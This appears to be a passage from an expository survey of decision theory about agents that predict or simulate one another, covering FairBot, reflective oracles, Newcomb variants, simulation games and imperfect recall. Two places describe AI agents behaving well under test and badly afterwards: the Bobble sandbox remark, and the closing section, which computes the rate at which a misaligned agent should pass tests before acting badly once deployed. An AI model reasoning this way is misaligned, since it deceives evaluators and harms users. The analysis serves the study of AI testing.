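An agent can also forecast another without running it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) developed programs that reason about each other's code. The basic one, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that each would wait for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument. Let C be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

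1. Suppose there is a proof of C. FairBot then finds it and cooperates, so C is true.
2. This reasoning uses only FairBot's code, so FairBot's own proof system can carry it out. The system therefore proves □C → C.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves C.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which led a program to take $5 instead of $10, here leads both players to cooperate and get 2 each instead of 1. If FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, FairBot can't find a proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so it defects too. P(defect □→ FairBot cooperates) is therefore 0, and defecting earns 1.

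FairBot is not always the best program to submit. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3. It also needs a proof search of unlimited length, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and speed, which lets them reason about themselves and each other by proof. According to Cooper and colleagues, the remaining practical difficulty is that it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent such as a large neural network, and FairBot defects when it finds no proof.

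### Oracles that answer at random

Reflective oracles are a more general way to let agents forecast each other. The halting oracle used earlier answers questions about ordinary programs, while a reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that call it. A program can query the oracle about whether another program returns a given output with probability above some threshold. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than the threshold and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

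The oracle's random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will go left with probability above one half, then goes right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. A definite answer would be false either way. The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, and the program goes left with probability exactly one half, at which the oracle may give either answer. In *Death in Damascus*, suppose the traveller asks the oracle where Death will be and goes to the other city, while Death asks where the traveller will be and goes there. The only consistent solution is for each to choose Damascus with probability one half. The traveller then survives half the time, for an expected value of 5, as at the end of Skyrms's deliberation.

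The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. If a program cooperates with probability 0.3, defects with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may assign cooperation any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and it assigns the rest to defection. Wyeth and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a reflective oracle exists for programs with any finite number of possible outputs, and that it is limit-computable. This means an ordinary program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the oracle's probabilities, though in general nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. The construction starts with a rough, partial oracle and extends it in steps, with probabilities in multiples of 1/2ᵏ at step k.

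An oracle guarantees a consistent answer, but there may be several. Suppose that each of two programs cooperates if the oracle reports that the other cooperates with probability above one half. Three outcomes are consistent: both always cooperate, both always defect, or each cooperates half the time, with expected payoffs of 2, 1 and 1.5 respectively. The same two programs can produce any of these outcomes, depending on which oracle the players have.

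The table compares the methods. "Defecting" means submitting a program that always defects.

| How the other program decides | P(defect □→ it cooperates) | Payoff from defecting | Payoff if both players submit this program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the opponent and copies it | 0 | 1 | None, because neither run ends |
| Compares the two texts | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grounded simulation | ε | 1 + 2ε | 2 |
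| Looks for a proof of cooperation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies the opponent's likelier act, using an oracle | 0 | 1 | 2, 1.5 or 1, depending on the oracle |

### Which agent adapts to the other

In these examples both players have the same abilities. When one player can predict the other better, the better predictor can end up with less. In Slepnev's number game, the program foresees that the human will write 9, so it settles for $1. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a first mover's advantage, which she has only because she cannot predict the program in detail.

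Whether the program made a mistake depends on how the human chooses her number. She may know the program's policy and choose the number that earns her the most, or she may know only its reputation and write 9 whatever its policy is.

| Program's policy | Number written by a human who knows the policy | Program's payoff against her | Program's payoff against a human who writes 9 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
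| Write 10 minus the human's number | 9 | $1 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | $5 | $0 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | $9 | $0 |

(Against the policy in the top row, the human could try to get the whole $10 by writing 10, but the program would then earn nothing whatever it wrote, so she could not count on its writing 0.)

In Slepnev's story the human does not know in detail how the program works, so the last column applies. It is correct to hold the human's 9 fixed, and the program does best by writing 1. A designer whose program will meet people who have studied its code should use the other column, where the human's number varies with the policy. The hard cases are those where the other agent's forecast depends on the policy but the chooser can also work out what the forecast is.

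### A chooser that can compute the forecast

Gary Drescher described such a case, which decision theorists call Agent Simulates Predictor. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor cannot run the chooser's program in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the chooser's decision theory and computing power. The chooser has enough computing power to run the predictor, so before choosing, it can work out whether the opaque box is full.

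Once the chooser has computed the predictor's forecast, it assigns probability 1 or 0 to the million being in the opaque box, and supposing a different choice doesn't seem to change that. Two-boxing then earns $1,000 more, so the chooser takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating the chooser in detail, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The chooser correctly computes that the predictor forecast two-boxing, and gets $1,000. A chooser without the computing power to work out the forecast might have got the million.

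Slepnev devised a formal model of the problem, and the post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through two versions of it. Both use Peano Arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA proves only truths, but PA cannot prove the same about ZFC. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the chooser will one-box. The chooser uses the proof search described earlier, which starts with the best outcome.

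| Predictor searches | Chooser searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | One box, full, $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All proofs in PA | Two boxes, empty, $1,000 |

In the top row the chooser has stronger axioms but less computing power. Its run is finite, so PA can prove what the chooser returns. ZFC also proves that PA's theorems are true. If the limit on proof length is large enough, the chooser can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes. No act provably leads to $1,001,000, but one-boxing provably leads to $1,000,000, so the chooser takes one box.

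The bottom row reverses the roles. Now the predictor's run is finite and PA can trace it.

1. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that the box is full. The chooser then proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, and takes both boxes.
2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that too. The best outcome the chooser can prove is $1,000 from two-boxing, so it again takes both boxes.
3. ZFC can carry out this reasoning quickly. The predictor therefore proves that the chooser takes both boxes, and leaves the box empty.

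A commenter on the post suggests that two-boxing may be right here. The chooser reasons in PA, which does not prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the chooser has no guarantee that the forecast will match its choice. It does have a proof of what the forecast is. If you can work out what is in a sealed forecast by a stranger of unknown reliability, it seems reasonable to treat the contents as settled. The commenter is still troubled by the conditionals that the chooser proves. It proves that one-boxing pays nothing and finds no proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, although the predictor would have filled the box for a chooser it could prove would one-box.

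The alternative is to choose a policy before computing the forecast. The policy assigns an act to each forecast the chooser might compute. The forecast then plays the same role as seeing inside the large box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

| Policy | If the forecast is "one box" | If the forecast is "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000, forecast correct | $0, forecast wrong |
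| Always take both | $1,001,000, forecast wrong | $1,000, forecast correct |
| Do what the forecast says | $1,000,000, forecast correct | $1,000, forecast correct |
| Do the opposite | $1,001,000, forecast wrong | $0, forecast wrong |

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser that has already computed the forecast compares the payoffs given that forecast, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whichever forecast it is. A chooser that has not yet computed the forecast, but trusts the predictor to be right, considers only the outcomes where the forecast is correct. Always taking one box then earns $1,000,000, and always taking both earns $1,000. Matching the forecast could earn either amount.

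The last policy shows that the predictor cannot be accurate about every policy, since a chooser that runs the predictor and then does the opposite makes every forecast wrong. In the formal model with the ZFC predictor, the chooser would not profit from this. Assuming that ZFC proves only truths, the predictor cannot prove which act the chooser will take, so it leaves the box empty by default. The chooser computes this, takes the empty box and gets nothing.

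Holding the forecast fixed is defensible because the chooser knows what it is, and taking the second box adds $1,000. The case for letting it vary is that the predictor bases its forecast on how the chooser decides, including what the chooser does after calculating a forecast. This is the same dispute over acts and policies, except that the chooser calculates what is in the box instead of seeing it. Someone who thinks a chooser should take both boxes after seeing that one is full will say the same when the chooser has calculated that it is full. For opponents of that view, Agent Simulates Predictor adds a practical difficulty, because the chooser has to learn that a reliable predictor is involved and then settle its policy before calculating what the predictor did. An agent that calculates everything it can before choosing will always settle its policy too late.

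### Players who may give themselves away

An agent can forecast another's action without reading its code. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, consider players whose change of plan others may detect. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a larger amount p. Each firm discusses its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other not to sue, but believes that if it decided to sue, the other would find out with probability δ and sue as well. Suing is worth r − δp and not suing is worth 0, so the firm should not sue if δp is greater than r. With r = 1 and p = 20, a 6% chance of a leak is enough to make suing the worse choice. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might even benefit from spying on each other.

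The payoffs used for the prisoner's dilemma correspond to r = 1 and p = 2, so cooperation requires δ above one half. The same condition applies to grounded simulation, which detects a defector with probability 1 − ε. The opponent who mirrors the chooser with some probability had to be right more than 75% of the time, because that opponent's errors also hurt cooperators, whereas a leak hurts only a firm that decides to sue.

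Halpern and Pass represent these beliefs with a function f. For a state of the world ω, a player i and a strategy σ, f(ω, i, σ) is the state that would result if player i switched to σ, after the other players had made whatever changes followed. The function has to meet two conditions:

- Player i plays σ in the resulting state.
- If player i already plays σ in ω, the resulting state is ω itself.

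The second condition is centering. The probabilities under a supposed switch come from imaging, with f supplying the nearest state. A strategy is rational if no alternative has higher expected utility, when each is evaluated with its own imaged probabilities. f returns a single state rather than a range of possible reactions, but a detailed enough description of each state can include whether a leak would occur.

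Standard game theory corresponds to the special case where one player's switch doesn't change anyone else's strategy or beliefs, which makes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational. Halpern and Pass ask what follows if f can be anything, provided that all players are rational, each believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched, and so on. Their main theorem is that the possible strategies are those that survive repeated removal of "minimax dominated" ones. A strategy is minimax dominated if its highest possible payoff is lower than the lowest possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation can yield 2 and defection can yield anywhere from 1 to 3, so both survive.

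Repeated removal can still narrow the choice in other games. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to k. Each receives utility equal to the smaller number, and the player with the larger number receives an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while any higher number yields at least 1.5, so nobody announces 1. Once 1 is removed, announcing 2 yields at most 2, while any higher number yields at least 2.5. Repeating this leaves only k, whatever the players believe about each other's reactions.

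The theorem rules out neither option in Newcomb's problem. One-boxing can pay $1,000,000 or nothing, and two-boxing can pay $1,001,000 or $1,000. Each option's best payoff exceeds the other's worst, so neither is minimax dominated. The framework allows either choice, depending on f, and players must supply their own beliefs about how others would react. The later paper *Translucent Players* (2014) uses the framework to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas, and defines an equilibrium in which players cooperate with positive probability.

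### Paying to simulate

The predictor in Newcomb's problem always makes a forecast and always responds to it in the same way. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) make simulation optional. One player may pay an amount c to learn exactly what the other will do, and then choose the best response. The simulated player does not find out whether a simulation took place, or cannot react to it.

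In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts the AI and Bobble has instructed it to cooperate, each side gains $25,000. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Bobble takes the entire $150,000, including Alice's savings. Without simulation, in every equilibrium Bobble defects with high probability and Alice walks away, so neither gains anything.

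Bobble now shares part of the AI's code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to simulate it. If she always paid, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she would have no reason to pay. The game has a new equilibrium where both sides vary what they do.

- **Bobble** defects with probability 7/100. Trusting blindly is then worth 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 to Alice. Simulating is worth 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is also $16,250.
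- **Alice** simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Defecting is then worth 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 to Bobble, the same as cooperating.

The probabilities of trust under Bobble's two options are P(cooperate □→ Alice trusts) = 1 and P(defect □→ Alice trusts) = 1/6. These probabilities come from the equilibrium, whereas descriptions of Newcomb's problem stipulate how the predictor behaves. The old equilibrium, where Alice walks away, remains possible.

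If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice still simulates at a rate of 5/6, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs do not depend on c. Bobble defects with probability c/$100,000, and so defects less often as c falls. Alice's expected gain is $25,000 − 1.25c, so she does better than by walking away if simulation costs less than $20,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, the simulator's strategy stays constant as the price changes while the simulated player's strategy changes in proportion, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes character.

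They also prove that simulation helps both players when lack of trust is the only obstacle. More exactly, suppose that both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could openly commit to an act in advance. Then, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, some equilibrium with simulation is better for both than every original equilibrium. The theorem excludes certain ties between the simulator's best responses that matter to the other player. For games without such ties, finding all the equilibria when the reduction is small takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table. In general, though, it is computationally hard even to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as all the original ones.

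Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it, as in the number game. Consider a game with these payoffs, the simulator's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the players settle on Down and Left, and the simulator gets 2. If the simulator always simulates the other player before choosing, the other player can choose Right, knowing that the simulator will respond with Up, its best response. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player 2. Kovařík and colleagues show that this can happen even when simulation is free and voluntary, because free simulation creates an additional equilibrium that is worse for the simulator.

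Simulation can leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each, and the first would protect their share with a four-letter password. The second has a one in 456,976 chance of guessing it and would go to jail for a wrong guess, so the partnership is safe. But if the second person can easily simulate the first, they can learn the password and take the money. The first person foresees this and turns down the partnership.

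These results assume that simulation is perfectly reliable, available to only one player, and able to predict even the other player's random choices. Kovařík and colleagues add that the simulated agent might supply false code or change its code after sharing it. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction. An AI that recognised Alice's sandbox could cooperate there and take her savings afterwards, so she would have paid $7,000 for a wrong forecast.

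## When the chooser may be the simulated copy

If a simulated chooser cannot tell that it is simulated, a real chooser cannot be sure that it is real. Aaronson's *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005) uses this to argue for one-boxing without abandoning causal reasoning. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a reliable predictor must contain another you. Pinching yourself would not reveal which one you are, because the copy would do the same. If you are the copy, your choice determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box without any backward causation.

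The causalist still intervenes on a single act in a single run, but the chooser doesn't know which run that is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, since someone could know every fact about the world and still not know where they are in it.

### The gain from one-boxing

Suppose the predictor runs one exact copy without faults, and the chooser cares only about how much money the original ends up with. Let q be the chooser's credence that it is the copy.

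- If it is the copy, one-boxing fills the opaque box and two-boxing leaves it empty. Whatever the original does later, one-boxing gains the original $1,000,000.
- If it is the original, the contents of the box are already settled, and one-boxing loses $1,000.

The expected gain from one-boxing is 1,000,000q − 1,000(1 − q). This is $499,500 at q = 1/2 and positive whenever q is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%. With the usual 1% fault rate, the gain at q = 1/2 falls to $489,500 and the threshold hardly changes.

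In this version with faults, P(one-box □→ full) exceeds P(two-box □→ full) by 0.98q, or 0.49 at q = 1/2. Under functional decision theory, the difference is 0.98, because its counterfactuals change both runs at once. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that a chooser who may be a simulation can influence either the real act or the prediction, but not both.

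The same reasoning leads a causalist to pay in counterfactual mugging, if the predictor works by simulation. When the coin lands heads, the predictor has to simulate the chooser hearing that it landed tails. Someone who hears "tails" may therefore be the simulated copy, in which case the coin landed heads. One chooser hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so the credence in being the copy is 1/2. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, which is what the policy of paying was worth before the toss. Hearing "tails" no longer settles how the coin landed, so the critics' objection that paying requires people to ignore what they know does not apply here.

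### Whether there is a copy, and what it wants

A predictor may not need a copy of the chooser. One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the chooser could base the choice on anything, such as whether some words from a childhood memory have an odd number of letters, so anyone who can predict the choice can predict everything else about the chooser. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited computing power, could base a choice on any aspect of their experience. The first reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the chooser knew and accepted it.

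That last objection is hard to answer. Such a predictor could be very accurate without containing anything like the chooser, so q would be 0 and a causalist would take both boxes. The same goes for a predictor that proves what the program returns.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser could identify with the prediction even if the predictor runs no simulation, because whether something counts as the chooser might depend only on how it behaves or functions, and the prediction always matches the chooser's act. This extends the argument to more predictors but makes it less distinctive. The number q would no longer measure the chooser's uncertainty about which of two runs is theirs, and the chooser would again have to decide which processes are similar enough to count, as in functional decision theory.

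Even an exact simulation might have no point of view. FQxI's *Outside the Box*, an article on physicists' approaches to the problem, quotes the widely held belief that a good enough simulation of a brain has experiences indistinguishable from the original's. Someone who rejects this could notice that they are conscious and conclude that they are the original. A program cannot use that method, because both runs execute the same instructions on the same input. If one run outputs "I am the original", the other does too, and one of the outputs is false.

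Aaronson also stipulates that the copy wants to maximise the real person's earnings. A copy that cared only about its own rewards would gain nothing by filling the original's box, so one-boxing would lose its advantage. Readers of *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, where Aaronson presented the solution again, asked what the simulated chooser would find in the box and why the predictor would not end the simulation once it had the answer.

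Very little concern for the original is enough to restore that advantage. Suppose the copy values a dollar for the original at w times a dollar for itself, and treats its simulated $1,000 as real money. At q = 1/2, the gain from one-boxing is 500,000w − 1,000, which is positive if w is above 0.002. The stipulated goal is also natural for software, since a designer can define success as the balance of one bank account, and both runs will then act to increase it.

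### The absent-minded driver

A program that runs once in the predictor's computer and once in the chooser's follows the same policy at two points it cannot tell apart. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example of this situation in 1997. A motorway has two identical exits, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1.

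Since the exits look the same, his policy can only be a probability p of continuing. Its value before he sets out is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0.

Now the driver reaches an exit. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so it seems reasonable to have credence 0.6 that this is the first and 0.4 that it is the second. If he switches to a new probability r of continuing, here and at any later exit, his expected payoff is 0.6(4r − 3r²) + 0.4(4 − 3r). Keeping r = 2/3 gives 1.6, but r = 1/3 gives 1.8, so he wants to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit. Battigalli (1997) describes this as one of Piccione and Rubinstein's main points: a person may want to abandon the best advance plan while carrying it out,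 even though their preferences never change. The only policy this driver would keep is continuing with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of just 1.19 when evaluated in advance.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver has misdescribed his choice. At an exit he decides only what to do there. If there is another exit, he will decide again when he reaches it, so for now he should take his behaviour there as given. With p = 2/3, continuing from the first exit is worth 2, the average of 4 and 1 with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Continuing from the second is worth 1. The values on the spot are then

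- continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had also considered this reasoning. We can also avoid the problem by having players commit to their strategies before the game, as Halpern and Pass do in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*.

### Which beliefs go with which rule

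A chooser deciding on the spot needs a way to assign credences to the points where it might be, and a rule for what its choice at one point implies about the others. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) treats these separately. A causal rule changes the act at one point only, while an evidential rule treats the choice as evidence of the same choice at every point the chooser cannot tell apart from the current one.

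Cooper and colleagues illustrate the dispute over credences with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. The original chooses in either case, while the copy exists only on tails. The case is structured like the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and does not remember any earlier waking.

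"Halfers" keep their credence in heads at 1/2 and split the other 1/2 equally between the two choosers on tails, so their credence in being the copy is 1/4. "Thirders" make each credence proportional to the expected number of choosers in that position, so their credence in being the copy is 1/3.

With the usual $1,000 in the transparent box, causal thirders and causal halfers both take one box. Their choices differ if the transparent box holds $400,000. In advance, one-boxing is then worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000. For a causal thirder, one-boxing gains 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667. For a causal halfer, it yields 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, so the halfer takes both boxes and departs from the advance plan.

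The table gives the policy each pairing supports for the driver, and the amount in the transparent box below which it recommends one-boxing.

| How the chooser decides | Driver's probability of continuing | One-box if the transparent box holds less than |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 2/3 | $500,000 |
| Causal rule, thirder | 2/3 | $500,000 |
| Causal rule, halfer | about 0.74 | $333,333 |
| Evidential rule, halfer | 2/3 | $500,000 |
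| Evidential rule, thirder | about 0.53 | $666,667 |

Two pairings of a decision rule with a way of assigning credences reproduce the advance plan, because each counts every effect of a policy once. A causal rule counts the effect of an act at only one point, and a thirder makes up for the omitted effects by giving twice the weight to a history with two such points. An evidential rule already counts the effects of changing the act at every point, so it needs a halfer's credences. With a thirder's credences, it would count the effects in two-point histories twice.

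For the driver, the causal thirder's difference in expected payoff between continuing and leaving, multiplied by the expected number of exits reached, 1 + p, is 4 − 6p. This is the slope of the advance value, 4p − 3p². The slope is zero at the best plan, so the driver finds nothing to improve. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the best advance plan always passes the causal thirder's test, provided that everything that depends on the chooser's policy does so through exact copies.

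These results do not show whether halfers or thirders are right. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* examines the strategy of judging such beliefs by whether they lead to reasonable choices. In the table, each belief leads to good choices with one rule and bad choices with the other, so anyone using this strategy would first have to settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

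Cooper and colleagues also take a side in that dispute by defining the "advance plan" as the policy with the highest expected utility given that the chooser has it. If a predictor relied on the chooser's DNA at birth, a causalist planning at any later time would still decide to take both boxes.

### Other agents who are not exact copies

Cooper and colleagues ask whether the causal thirder's method can work when another agent only resembles the chooser. In their example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate with probability

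F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is the probability Theodora would have if she simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Theodora makes the decision twice, with her memory erased in between, so the model contains six simulations. Dorothea then has credence 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is one of the simulations, and the best advance plan passes the causal test.

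Nobody in this story runs a simulation. Dorothea chooses the number of copies to fit the formula for F, which already states how Theodora's behaviour varies with hers. The method therefore shows that a causal rule can reproduce the advance plan, but Dorothea cannot use it to find out how closely her twin resembles her. Cooper and colleagues extend the method to any dependence that varies smoothly with the policy. They also show that if the dependence jumps, in some cases no reasonable theory of self-location makes a causal rule agree with the best plan.

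### When choosing on the spot supports a worse plan

The best plan passes the causal thirder's test, but much worse plans can pass it too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer road where only a driver who continues twice and then leaves earns anything, a payoff of 6. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth about 0.89. But a driver who is certain that he always leaves must be at the first exit, and if he continued just this once, he would leave at the next exit and still get nothing. The causal rule therefore gives him no reason to change. An evidential rule does, because when he considers continuing with probability 1/2, he supposes that he does so at every exit, which is worth 6/8 = 0.75.

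Tewolde and colleagues call a policy an equilibrium under a rule if following the rule never leads the chooser to depart from the policy. For a single chooser, every best policy is an evidential equilibrium and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but the converses are false. A bad policy can also be an evidential equilibrium if the chooser can tell the decision points apart. For example, someone who presses one button on Monday and another on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, can settle on the worse pair just as Alice and Bob did. The two rules agree whenever the chooser never meets the same situation twice in one history.

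When the chooser has an opponent, there may be no stable advance plan. In Tewolde and colleagues' penalty shoot-out, the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first pick, and the shot can succeed only if the two picks match. If she picks at random each time, half her shots fail because the picks differ, so she would do better to choose the same side every time. But then the goalkeeper can block every shot. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that an equilibrium always exists if each player follows the causal rule and takes their own behaviour at other points as given.

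### Testing an agent that may be in a simulation

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this analysis to AI agents that developers test in simulation before deployment. The agent must not recognise a test or remember earlier ones, so it is in the same position as the absent-minded driver.

In one of their examples, a misaligned agent gets 10 for acting badly once deployed, 1 for acting well, and nothing if it acts badly in a test. Say the developer runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. An agent that acts well with probability g can expect

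(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

The first factor is the agent's chance of reaching deployment. Always acting badly is worth 2 and always acting well is worth 1, but the best policy, acting well about 55% of the time, is worth about 2.43. The tests therefore give even a misaligned agent a reason to behave well more than half the time.

A causal thirder might never find that policy. If it is certain that it always acts badly, it has credence 0.8 that this is the first test and 0.2 that it has been deployed. Passing the test would be worth 2, because the thirder would then have a 20% chance of being deployed and getting 10. Acting well this once is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, while acting badly is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. So it keeps acting badly, although both it and the developer would prefer the better policy.

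Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues on 61 problems, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but small ones. Programs that search only for a causal equilibrium handled much larger problems. The fastest were often those based on regret matching, which shifts probability towards acts that would have done better in earlier rounds. In the reported cases where the solver established the best value, these programs reached it too. But Tewolde and colleagues constructed a problem where all of these programs settle on a policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best.
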